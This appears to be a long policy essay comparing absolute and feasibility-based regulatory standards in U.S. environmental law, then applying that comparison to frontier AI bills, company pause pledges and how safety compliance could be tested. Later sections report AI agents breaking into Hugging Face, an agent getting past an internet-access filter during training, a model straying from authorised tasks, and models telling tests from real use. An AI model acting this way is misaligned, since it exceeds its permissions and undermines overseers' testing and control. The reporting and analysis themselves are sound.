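In *The Dilemma of Toxic Substance Regulation* (1988), the policy scholar John Mendeloff argued that overregulation at OSHA caused underregulation. OSHA set very strict limits for the few substances it tackled, which gave employers good reason to fight each limit. OSHA therefore spent years defending its rules and left hundreds of other chemicals with outdated limits or none. Mendeloff thought milder limits on many more substances would protect workers better.

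Suppose ten chemicals each kill 100 workers a year, and a strict limit on a chemical would prevent 90 of those deaths while a mild one would prevent 60. If OSHA has time to set only two strict limits, it saves 180 lives a year. If it could instead set mild limits on all ten chemicals, it would save 600, but if it could set only three, it would save 180. The case for mild limits therefore depends on how many more limits the agency could set by making them mild.

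The history of toxic air pollutants fits Mendeloff's argument well, since EPA issued far more limits once Congress switched to technology-based standards. Before the switch, according to *The Trial of Hazardous Air Pollution Regulation*, environmental groups had pressed EPA to list many more pollutants and were willing in exchange to accept limits based on the best available technology.

OSHA's record gives critics of absolute standards less support, because OSHA sets feasibility standards. In 1989 it tried something close to Mendeloff's remedy by issuing limits for 428 substances in one rule, taking most of them from existing professional recommendations. A federal appeals court struck down the rule in 1992 because OSHA had not shown, for each substance, that the risk was significant and the limit feasible. In that case, the burden of proof held OSHA back more than the strictness of its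 limits did.

Graham, in *The Failure of Agency-Forcing*, faults the old law on toxic air pollutants for setting strict limits and short deadlines while letting EPA decide, without guidance, which pollutants to list. EPA had less of this freedom with common air pollutants. When it declined to list lead, environmentalists sued, and in 1976 a court ordered EPA to list it. Giovinazzo (2006), in *Defending Overstatement*, quotes the judges as calling gaps in scientific knowledge "irrelevant". Strict rules seem most likely to lead to inaction when the agency also controls whether they apply.

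In his 1990 article *Paradoxes of the Regulatory State*, Cass Sunstein agreed that very strict statutes can produce too few rules, and added that strict rules for new products can keep older and more dangerous ones in use. The Delaney Clause had a similar effect, keeping out new additives while saccharin stayed on sale. But Sunstein also criticized some achievable standards. He argued that requiring the best available technology discourages invention, because a firm that finds something better may then have to install it.

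### Symbolic laws

In the 1990 article *The Pathology of Symbolic Legislation*, John Dwyer argued that legislators gain by voting for health and against "trading lives for dollars" while leaving the hard choices to an agency. The agency cannot carry out the law as written, so it delays or quietly enforces something weaker. It also hides its real reasons, which makes them harder for the public to challenge.

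Giovinazzo defends such laws but accepts much of this description. He argues that when EPA calls a small risk acceptable for a pollutant with no known safe level, the agency must be considering the cost of eliminating that risk. This may go too far, because an Administrator can apply Breyer's test of what risks people ordinarily tolerate without estimating a particular rule's cost. But people's tolerance of a risk does reflect what it would cost to avoid it.

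Congress knew about the difficulty. In 1977 a House committee wrote that the assumption of a safe threshold "appears to be false", but called it "a necessary myth to permit the setting of some standards". Senator Edmund Muskie, the main sponsor of that year's amendments, acknowledged that EPA's standards did not give the full protection the law described. Tarlock, in *Environmental Law*, cites research showing that the drafters of the Clean Water Act knew the country could not end all discharges into rivers by 1985, and planned a study partway through to decide what to do next. These legislators were not naive, but they could have been either posturing or acting strategically.

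James Henderson and Richard Pearson wrote in 1978 about the limits of what they called "aspirational commands". Giovinazzo uses the term for goals that Congress set without knowing whether or how anyone could reach them. The air quality standards were goals of this kind. More than half of the 230 counties that violated them at the time of the 1990 amendments were still doing so twelve years later. Yet the air improved, largely because states and EPA turned the goal into limits on particular factories and vehicles. Apparently, an aspirational command can be useful only if someone else has a duty that a court or inspector can enforce.

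### The statute as an opening bid

Daniel Farber used "slippage" for the gap between what environmental law requires and what officials enforce. *The Paradox of (Eco)Pragmatism* (Grodsky 2003) explains that slippage includes missed deadlines and negotiated alternatives to a rule. Farber described standards as "opening gambits in a prolonged bargaining process". A firm with high compliance costs will resist harder, and officials will worry about lost jobs, while a firm that does great harm will attract more enforcement and citizen suits. Farber therefore expected enforcement to be strictest where compliance is cheap and the harm is large, which is roughly where a cost-benefit analyst would want it.

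The Endangered Species Act gives this account some support. On San Bruno Mountain, near San Francisco, developers and conservationists agreed to allow building that would harm some endangered mission blue butterflies if the developers preserved and improved the remaining habitat. The law prohibited this, so Congress created the incidental take permit in 1982 to allow such deals. Grodsky argues that landowners negotiate them only because they would otherwise face the ban on harming listed animals. Congress's earlier laws, passed in 1966 and 1969, were less strict and told agencies to protect species where "practicable". President Nixon concluded in 1972 that those laws did not let officials act early enough.

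But the parties with the most bargaining power are not always those with the highest compliance costs. A wealthy developer can press the White House about the Houston toad, while an obscure plant may have no organised defenders. Slippage also makes a law less likely to force new technology, because firms have less reason to invest if they expect the government to settle for less.

Farber preferred a milder rule than the laws he described. It would require every feasible reduction in risk unless the cost was grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Grodsky objects that regulators may not discover what is feasible until firms are under pressure. If Congress had first asked what carmakers could do, it might never have demanded a 90% cut in emissions.

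### Goals that outlast governments

Giovinazzo compares Congress to Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast because he knew he could not resist the sirens. Everyone benefits a little from cleaner air, while a few powerful industries bear most of the cost and lobby against each new rule. Congress made it harder for later officials to give in to the lobbying by ruling out arguments about cost and feasibility in advance.

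This changes who has to justify themselves. In 1979 the D.C. Circuit held that EPA faced an "especially heavy" burden when it tried to exempt small polluters because regulating them would be difficult. Judge Gilliam used the same phrase in 2026 about the late fine-particle designations. In 2002 the D.C. Circuit ruled that EPA could not give the Washington area a later ozone deadline without the stricter duties that normally came with it, even though pollution from upwind states made the original deadline impossible to meet.

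In *Lessons from the Clean Air Act*, Carlson and Burtraw (2019) put more weight on the Act's procedures than on its absolute wording. They credit the Act's survival under presidents of both parties to regular scientific reviews, fixed deadlines, citizen suits and state powers. They want agencies to have broad discretion, but warn that an agency with no deadlines may do nothing.

Events since 2025 support only part of the claim about durability. The 2024 limit on fine particles has so far survived a hostile administration. But officials lifted duties under the toxic air and species laws by using exemptions those laws allow, and Congress cancelled California's waiver to set its own car emissions standards.

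A strict law can also provoke so much opposition that people end up with less protection than a moderate law would have given. Yaffee's example is the constitutional ban on alcohol, which Americans adopted in 1919 and repealed in 1933.

### Starting from what industry can do

In *The Triumph of Technology-Based Standards* (2000), Wendy Wagner argued for achievable standards. Regulators can more easily find out what a piece of equipment does than what dose of a chemical is safe, so they can write rules faster, defend them in court and check whether firms comply. The surge in toxic air rules after 1990 is good evidence for her view.

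Still, regulated parties can miss deadlines even when the technology they need is already known. The Clean Water Act required public sewage plants to provide secondary treatment, an established process, by July 1977. Yaffee reports that only 33% of them met the deadline.

Driesen defends feasibility standards as fair because they avoid widespread plant closures, which would put a heavy burden on a small group of workers. Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner replied in *Against Feasibility Analysis* (2010) that the number of closures doesn't show how many people a rule would help. Suppose a rule would cost a rich industry $100 million a year and prevent one death. Under a feasibility standard, the regulator must adopt it because it is feasible. If a rule with the same cost would prevent 500 deaths in a poor industry but close most of its plants, the regulator must reject it.

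This is a serious objection, and the cotton dust limit shows how much harm a feasibility test can allow. Driesen answers that losing a job can ruin a family, and that agencies often cannot reliably value the illness they prevent. Cost estimates are unreliable too. OSHA expected the cotton dust rule to cost $500 million in 1977 dollars, but Grodsky cites a later study that put the cost at $250 million in 1983 dollars. An error of that size would distort both a feasibility test and a cost-benefit test.

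### The case for pollution charges

Many economists would replace a fixed limit with a charge on every ton of pollution. They argue, in Yaffee's summary, that a limit of 2 parts per million implies that air at 1.9 is harmless and air at 2.1 is very dangerous, even though harm usually rises gradually.

A charge can also achieve the same cut more cheaply. Suppose two plants each emit 100 tons, and cutting a ton costs $20 at the first and $80 at the second. A rule that makes each plant cut 50 tons costs them $5,000 together. Under a charge of $50 a ton, the first plant eliminates all its emissions for $2,000, and the second pays the charge and cuts nothing. Total emissions again fall by 100 tons. The second plant also has a continuing reason to invent a way to cut emissions for less than $50 a ton, whereas a plant that already meets a fixed limit gains nothing by going further.

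However, a regulator that does not know the plants' costs cannot be sure how much a charge will cut total pollution. A charge also lets pollution stay high around the second plant, which matters if the people living there bear the harm. The 1990 acid rain programme dealt with the first problem by capping total emissions and letting plants trade permits. Congress set the cap at about half of the power plants' existing emissions, and permits were much cheaper than expected. Grodsky attributes the low prices in the early years mainly to plants switching fuels, so they are weak evidence that trading caused invention.

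Carlson and Burtraw report that several market-based programmes proved less durable than traditional regulation. Charges are also a poor fit for irreversible harms. Yaffee thinks a prohibition makes most sense when the possible harm is extreme or when a society wants to protect a moral principle. Such a ban can specify how it will end, as California's moratorium on new nuclear plants did by lasting until there was a solution for storing the waste.

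### The cases compared

| Case | Can officials measure compliance? | How near was the technology? | Who must comply? | Was the sanction credible? | Main exits | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Yes, by testing before sale | Near for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide; further for nitrogen oxides | A few manufacturers | Partly; a sales ban was legal but drastic | One-year suspension; new deadlines from Congress | Major invention, with limits met years late |
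| Toxic air pollutants, 1970–90 | Emissions, yes; a safe level, no | Large cuts possible; zero often out of reach | Plants, once EPA acted | Little tested, because there were few limits | Not listing a pollutant; presidential exemption | Seven limits in twenty years |
| Food additives | Yes, with increasingly sensitive tests | Substitutes often existed | Food and chemical makers | Strong for new additives, weak for popular ones | Narrow definitions; delay; an act of Congress | Firms mostly switched; little sign of forced invention |
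| Ambient air | Yes, with monitors | Available for many sources; lacking for Los Angeles | States, then many separate polluters | Weak for missing the goal; stronger for breaking a source's limit | Later deadlines; excluded pollution | Much cleaner air, with repeated missed deadlines |
| Species | Often uncertain, because officials must predict harm | Usually available | Federal agencies and developers | Fairly strong, through court orders | Delay in listing; permits; committee exemptions | Many projects modified, few stopped; effect on species unclear |

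Car standards are the clearest case of rules successfully forcing invention. Officials could test the product, and engineers had a promising device. A few firms controlled the design, and competing suppliers stood to profit. The first suspension of the final standard was short and came with an interim limit, so manufacturers still had to make progress in the meantime.

Air quality improved under less favourable conditions because states and EPA gave individual polluters limits they could meet. Toxic air regulation stalled when EPA could prevent such duties from arising. Across the cases, regulation succeeded when it placed a specific duty on someone able to carry it out and outsiders could check whether they had done so.

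Five cases cannot establish that these conditions cause success. Even if each of the five features in the table had only two values, there would be 32 possible combinations, and the cases cover at most five. The cases are also well known because people fought over them, and all come from one country. Some of the ratings are partly circular, since the main evidence that a sanction lacked credibility is often that firms did not respond to it.

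The same carmakers faced the same sanction for all three pollutants, yet Congress abandoned the original nitrogen oxide limit for years and kept the one for hydrocarbons. This is weak evidence that a limit is more likely to give way when the technology needed to meet it is further off, because the health case for the nitrogen oxide limit had also weakened by then.

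## Which frontier AI rules and pledges are absolute

As of December 2026, no law in force sets an absolute standard for frontier AI. The main American and European laws require companies to write and follow their own safety rules. Several bills in Congress would let the government block a dangerous model, but most either count the model's benefits in its favour or let officials decide how much danger is acceptable. Two proposals to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that could outperform people at almost any intellectual task, come closest to an absolute standard.

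### State laws that leave the level to the company

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident must also be of a kind listed in the law, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

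These figures describe how bad an incident has to be, but the law sets no limit on how likely one may be. EPA's benzene rules, by comparison, specified a lifetime probability of one in 10,000. Under SB 53 the company picks its own thresholds and safeguards, and it may consider cost in choosing them. If it ignores its framework, the state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation. But the company can also rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days.

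New York's legislature went further in June 2025, when it passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Carnegie Endowment's *The State of State AI Law* (2025) explains that this version would have barred the release of models that pose certain risks. A large developer could not have deployed a model if that "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm", with critical harm defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage.

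The ban never took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it in the next session, a common bargain in New York. Technology companies had lobbied against the stricter text, and Hochul wanted New York and California to share a benchmark. The amendments of early 2026 replaced the ban on deployment with duties modelled on SB 53. They also lowered the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The amended law applies from 1 January 2027.

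Even the New York bill's original ban was not clearly absolute, because American courts usually judge whether a risk is "unreasonable" partly by what it would cost to avoid. Congress used the same term in the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, and EPA weighed costs under it for four decades. In 2016 Congress amended that law to require EPA to judge a chemical's risk "without consideration of costs or other nonrisk factors". The New York bill had no such clause, so a developer might have argued that a model's usefulness made its risk reasonable.

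California had tried a similar ban in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill would also have made developers liable for critical harms and required them to build in a "full shutdown" capability, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Carmakers won their extensions after Congress had adopted the 90% cut and the companies had begun work on it, whereas opponents of the two AI bans succeeded before any company had to comply. We therefore can't tell from either AI episode whether companies could have met the requirement.

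Illinois passed a frontier safety bill, SB 315, a few weeks before two members of Congress released a federal draft in June 2026 (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of one of the federal bills lists SB 315 with the California and New York laws as "closely related" statutes on transparency, auditing and incident reporting. By that description, SB 315 regulates how companies manage and disclose risk but does not set a required level of safety.

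### The European code on acceptable risk

The European Union's AI Act bans particular uses of AI outright, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, but requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission could impose fines from August 2026 of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

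A code of practice published in July 2025 makes the duty more specific. Companies that sign it promise to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. They must set out their criteria in advance, define measurable tiers of risk and allow a safety margin for uncertainty. This looks much like Judge Bork's two-step test for toxic air pollutants, in which EPA first decided what risk was acceptable and then added a margin.

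EPA made that decision for everyone, but under the code each company makes it for itself. The Commission can challenge weak criteria and can restrict or withdraw a model, but the code doesn't require a company to ignore cost or benefit when it decides what is acceptable. Signing is also voluntary. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed and Meta refused, though a company that doesn't sign must still satisfy the Act by other means.

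### The FRONTIER Act and the weighing of benefits

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. The bill is unusually explicit about the level of safety it demands, defining "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", considering the probability and size of both.

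This is close to a cost-benefit standard, but in one respect it requires less. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $100 billion and an expected catastrophic loss of $60 billion, and a $1 billion safeguard would reduce that loss to $20 billion. A cost-benefit standard would require the safeguard, because it prevents $40 billion of expected losses for $1 billion. Under the FRONTIER definition, the model is acceptable without it, because the expected benefits exceed the expected loss. The definition also allows a model to be more dangerous if people expect it to be more useful.

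Licensed private bodies, which the bill calls independent verification organisations, would apply this test. Only developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would have to hire one. A developer that broke these rules could owe up to $1 million per violation per day.

Another part of the bill is closer to an absolute standard. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding in writing that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", and that finding does not consider the model's benefits. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and renewal would require a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. A developer that defied an order could face penalties of up to $10 million per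 violation per day.

But the Secretary is permitted, not required, to act on such a risk. A Secretary who thought a suspension too expensive could decline to make the finding, much as EPA avoided setting expensive limits on toxic air pollutants by not listing the pollutants.

The bill was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026) when Trahan announced a revision in November. The July text would have stopped states from imposing new duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. Her new outline would keep more protective state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic*, 2026). The bill remains the least prescriptive of the three main AI bills and has no binding federal safety standards (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

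### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was privately pitching its own bill to members of Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report such a risk to the Commerce Department.

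Like the emergency power in the FRONTIER Act, this trigger depends only on the danger, not the benefit. But the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to issue the order, and the draft would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model. Judges deciding whether to halt an activity normally compare the harm to each side, unless Congress has already settled the question, as the Supreme Court found it had for the Tellico Dam. The judge could therefore still consider the model's benefits.

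If the government has to prove that a danger is "imminent", uncertainty also favors the developer. An air quality standard, by contrast, includes a margin of safety so that EPA can act before the evidence of harm is complete. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no AI incident so far has caused a billion dollars of damage or widespread deaths. The trigger could still apply, since it concerns foreseeable harm, but this record suggests that officials would rarely have a past case to cite.

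In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the draft would give up important state laws in return for transparency with little enforcement. He thinks Anthropic seems more worried about the government enforcing rules against it than about whether the government can enforce them against everyone. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, whom Mowshowitz quotes, calls the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act on rulemaking and emergency shutdowns. Bullock grants that a company might sensibly limit those powers if it did not trust the president who would use them. Anthropic had grounds for such distrust, because the federal government had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June.

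### Licences and government standards

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026 (news release, Targeted News Service, same date). It would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. OpenAI advocated licences for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

A licensing requirement puts the burden of proof on the applicant, but the standard for approval need not be absolute. The FDA must approve both medicines and food additives before sale. It weighs a medicine's benefits against its dangers, but the Delaney Clause requires it to reject any additive that causes cancer, whatever the benefits. Whether MONITOR would create an absolute standard therefore depends on what a developer must prove to get approval.

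The same is true of the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy that appeared in the same week. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used or released them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block any that seemed too dangerous. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could also require developers to observe "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and keep a specified amount of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research.

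Such a bound would be an absolute standard if the office based it only on safety. It would also be easier to express as a number than "acceptable risk", although officials would have to agree on how to measure capabilities. The draft would give the Secretary emergency powers almost at once, but most of its other provisions would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim considers that delay the draft's biggest problem.

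Some narrower bills contain exceptions that could matter more than their main rules. The American AI Security Act would have the National Security Agency review a model for 30 days, with a possible 30 more, and release would generally depend on the developer following the agency's recommendations. But if the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. A short-staffed agency could therefore let through a model it had not finished testing. EPA delays also often spare polluters new duties for a while, but under this bill a missed deadline would permanently clear the model for release.

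The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems, with penalties of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order. Its sponsors introduced it after agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The bill might not cover that breach, because it applies only to systems offered to outside customers, and only to incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", meaning tests that deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour. Broadband Breakfast reports that the breach began inside such a test, with a model OpenAI had not released.

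Senate leaders were working on a different approach in September. Their draft would give developers a duty of care to design products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let the government block unsafe products, subject to challenge in court (Stan, 2026, *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*). A duty of care normally requires only reasonable precautions, so developers could probably take cost into account.

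### Banning superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Its signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

The first condition is an absolute standard in form. It concerns only safety, so a developer could not satisfy it by showing that the system would be very valuable or that nobody knew how to make it safer. The statement leaves room for invention, because solving the safety problem would help end the ban. California's moratorium on new nuclear plants works similarly. The second condition is not limited to safety, since the public can support or oppose superintelligence for any reason, including its economic benefits.

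The statement has no legal force and does not specify who would decide whether scientists agreed. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would turn part of the idea into law. It would permanently prohibit developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing superintelligence. According to *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* in Tom's Guide, the bill's definition of superintelligence also covers any system that could, by its own planned actions, wipe out humanity or end human control.

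The bill's permanent ban on superintelligence comes closest to the Delaney Clause. Once officials found that a system belonged to the forbidden class, they could not permit it, whatever its benefits. The ban is stricter than the 2025 statement because it is permanent. It is not technology-forcing, since no safety invention would make superintelligence legal. The bill would also temporarily halt work on certain advanced models and create a federal department to approve others. Those parts might encourage safety research, depending on what the department required.

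Under the bill, some company decision-makers who recklessly broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could lose their assets and their permission to operate. A personal criminal penalty may be more credible than closing a whole industry, because a court can imprison one executive without putting thousands of other people out of work. But the bill was still in committee in the autumn.

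| Text | Level | May cost or benefit count? | Sanction | Main exits | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The developer's own framework | Yes, if the developer chooses | Up to $1 million per violation | Rewriting the framework | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | The developer's own framework | Yes, if the developer chooses | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Rewriting the framework | January 2027 |
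| EU AI Act and code | Systemic risk that the developer finds acceptable | Not ruled out | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Code is voluntary; the Act is not | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Yes, except in emergency findings | Up to $1 million a day; $10 million for defying an emergency order | Emergency orders expire | Frameworks due a year after enactment |
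| SAFE AI Act draft | Standards the government would write | Depends on those standards | Blocked release; liability for harm | Depends on those standards | Mostly 18 months after enactment |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Depends on the test for approval | No release without approval | Depends on the test for approval | Proposed |
| Anthropic's draft | No imminent risk above 50 casualties or $1 billion | Not in the trigger; perhaps in court | Court order | Only the Commerce Department may ask a judge | Proposed |
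| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | No superintelligence | No | Up to 20 years in prison; forfeiture | None for superintelligence itself | Proposed |
| 2025 statement | No superintelligence until it is safe and has public support | Not under the safety condition | None | Ends when both conditions hold | A call, not a bill |

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Companies set themselves stop rules before any of these laws existed. Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into levels by how dangerous their capabilities were and listed the safeguards each level required. If a model reached a level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic had to pause training or hold back the release. The policy made no exception for expensive pauses.

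It did allow exceptions. The first version said Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state were close to causing a catastrophe with AI. A 2024 version added that the company might lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protection. OpenAI added a similar clause to its safety framework in 2025.

Anthropic had to apply the rule in May 2025, when it could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, needed third-level protection. It released the model with third-level safeguards. About a week earlier, it had slightly narrowed its third-level security standard, which no longer required safeguards to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. An outsider cannot easily tell whether the company would have met the original standard.

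In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge. Under the new policy it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company now publishes safety roadmaps and regular reports on its models' risks. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training while rivals went ahead. Anthropic also argued that the science of measuring risk had left it unclear whether models had crossed the thresholds, that governments had shown little interest in regulation, and that no company could achieve the strongest safeguards alone.

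Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, told Time that the change was a sign that methods for assessing and limiting risk were not keeping up with the models. He also worried that without a fixed threshold, danger could grow gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm. A blunter criticism is that competition was foreseeable in 2023. People promise in advance to pause because they expect to be tempted to continue, so a promise that lapses when rivals are close gives little protection in the very situation it was made for.

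Kaplan's argument is still reasonable if a pause by Anthropic would only have handed the lead to a less careful company. In that case the original pledge was a mistake, and keeping it would have made things worse. But the argument depends on Anthropic's view that it is more careful than its rivals, a view it has an obvious interest in holding.

Among the older cases, the airbag mandate is the nearest parallel to Anthropic's policy change, because NHTSA could move its own deadline. Anthropic wrote the rules it had to follow, and the only sanction was damage to its reputation. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic changed the policy, but the law would not have prevented the change. Anthropic keeps a separate framework to comply with SB 53, and it could lawfully rewrite that framework too if it published its reasons.

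### OpenAI's pauses

A few months later, OpenAI stopped some of its work, although no statute required it to. In July 2026, it found that its agents had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face. It then suspended the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. This pause lasted two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

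On 1 September OpenAI announced that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was the first to reach "Critical", the highest level for cyberattacks in the company's safety framework. The rating did not stop OpenAI from starting to release Astra two days later, but it did lead the company to limit the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

The next pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to summer incidents in which agents probed American government websites. OpenAI promised to resume training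 only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

Days later OpenAI shelved the planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

These decisions count against the claim that competition prevents a company from pausing alone. OpenAI gave up training time and a product launch while its rivals kept working. But no absolute limit required OpenAI to pause. The company reacted to incidents that had already happened, and it chose how much to stop and when to restart. Outsiders would have no way of knowing if it regained confidence sooner because a rival was catching up.

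OpenAI also had business reasons to be careful. Customers do not want an agent that exceeds its instructions, and another break-in could have brought lawsuits and harsher regulation. Carmakers in 1970 had no such business reason to clean up exhaust. The closest AI equivalent to a dirty car would be a model that customers liked and that behaved well in tests but carried a small risk of disaster for everybody else. OpenAI's pauses are weak evidence of what a company would do with a model like that.

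## Whether compliance with an AI safety standard can be shown

The fine-particle standard is set in micrograms per cubic metre, which officials read from a monitor. The car standards were set in grams per mile, which EPA could measure by testing a car. A standard for catastrophic AI risk would need something equivalent. The three main candidates are a cap on the probability of harm, a capability threshold that triggers safeguards, and a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

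### A cap on the probability of harm

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, give an example of a cap under which a system would be unacceptable if it had at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that killed 1,000 people or more. They offer the number as an illustration, not a recommendation. The cap applies to each system separately, so 100 systems just under it could together carry a risk of about one in 100,000 a year.

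Testing can show that a failure rate is low, but only with a great many trials. If a system fails with probability p each time it is used, the chance that testers see no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. If they see none, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance is 5%. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the bound is about 3/n.

*Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026), for example, tested software that turns written requirements into engineering models and found no failures in 604 cases. That result gives 95% confidence that the failure rate was below about 0.5% for that mixture of cases. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) explains that multiplying the failure rate by the number of uses predicts how many failures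 will occur in use.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures at that rate in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 604 | 1 in 200 | 5 million |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

A developer would need a system much safer than the limit to be confident of passing. A system with a true failure rate of one in a million would have only a 5% chance of getting through three million trials without a failure. To have a 95% chance, its failure rate would have to be about sixty times lower. A regulator could allow one failure, but the test would then need about 4.7 million trials to support the same bound.

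Nobody can run such trials for a catastrophe. Showing directly that a system met Buhl and colleagues' cap would take about 30 million years of operation without a disaster. EPA could estimate the risk from benzene by studying leukaemia in workers who had breathed it, but there is no comparable record of AI disasters.

Analysts can instead divide a catastrophe into steps, estimate the probability of each and multiply. Suppose a disaster happens only if three safeguards all fail, and each safeguard has passed 600 trials without a failure. The trials then put each safeguard's failure rate below one in 200, and multiplying the three rates puts the chance of disaster below one in eight million. But if the same trick defeats all three safeguards, that chance could be as high as one in 200. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) points out that if failures may depend on each other in any way, testing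 the parts gives no better guarantee than testing the whole system.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a method that needs fewer trials. It measures how close each query in a small test comes to producing a failure, then extrapolates to the much larger number of queries in real use. The method helps with rare failures when the test queries resemble the real ones, but much less when they don't.

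### When users and conditions change

The 3/n rule assumes that each trial is an independent draw from the conditions the system will face in use. Ordinary customers' inputs may come close to this, but attackers' inputs do not. If one phrasing in ten million gets past a filter, three million random tests would miss it about three times in four. An attacker, however, searches for such phrasings deliberately and can post a successful one online for thousands of others to copy.

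After testing a model, companies also connect it to new tools, give it longer tasks or let more people use it. A car's emissions rise as its catalyst ages, and EPA could allow for that with a deterioration factor because it had measured how cars aged. Nobody has a comparable factor for changes such as giving a model access to email.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it can tell a test from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could distinguish records of test sessions from records of real ones. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real session, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three commercial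 families, the newest model scored highest. A 2025 study by Joe Needham and colleagues found scores of up to 0.83 with a different set of records.

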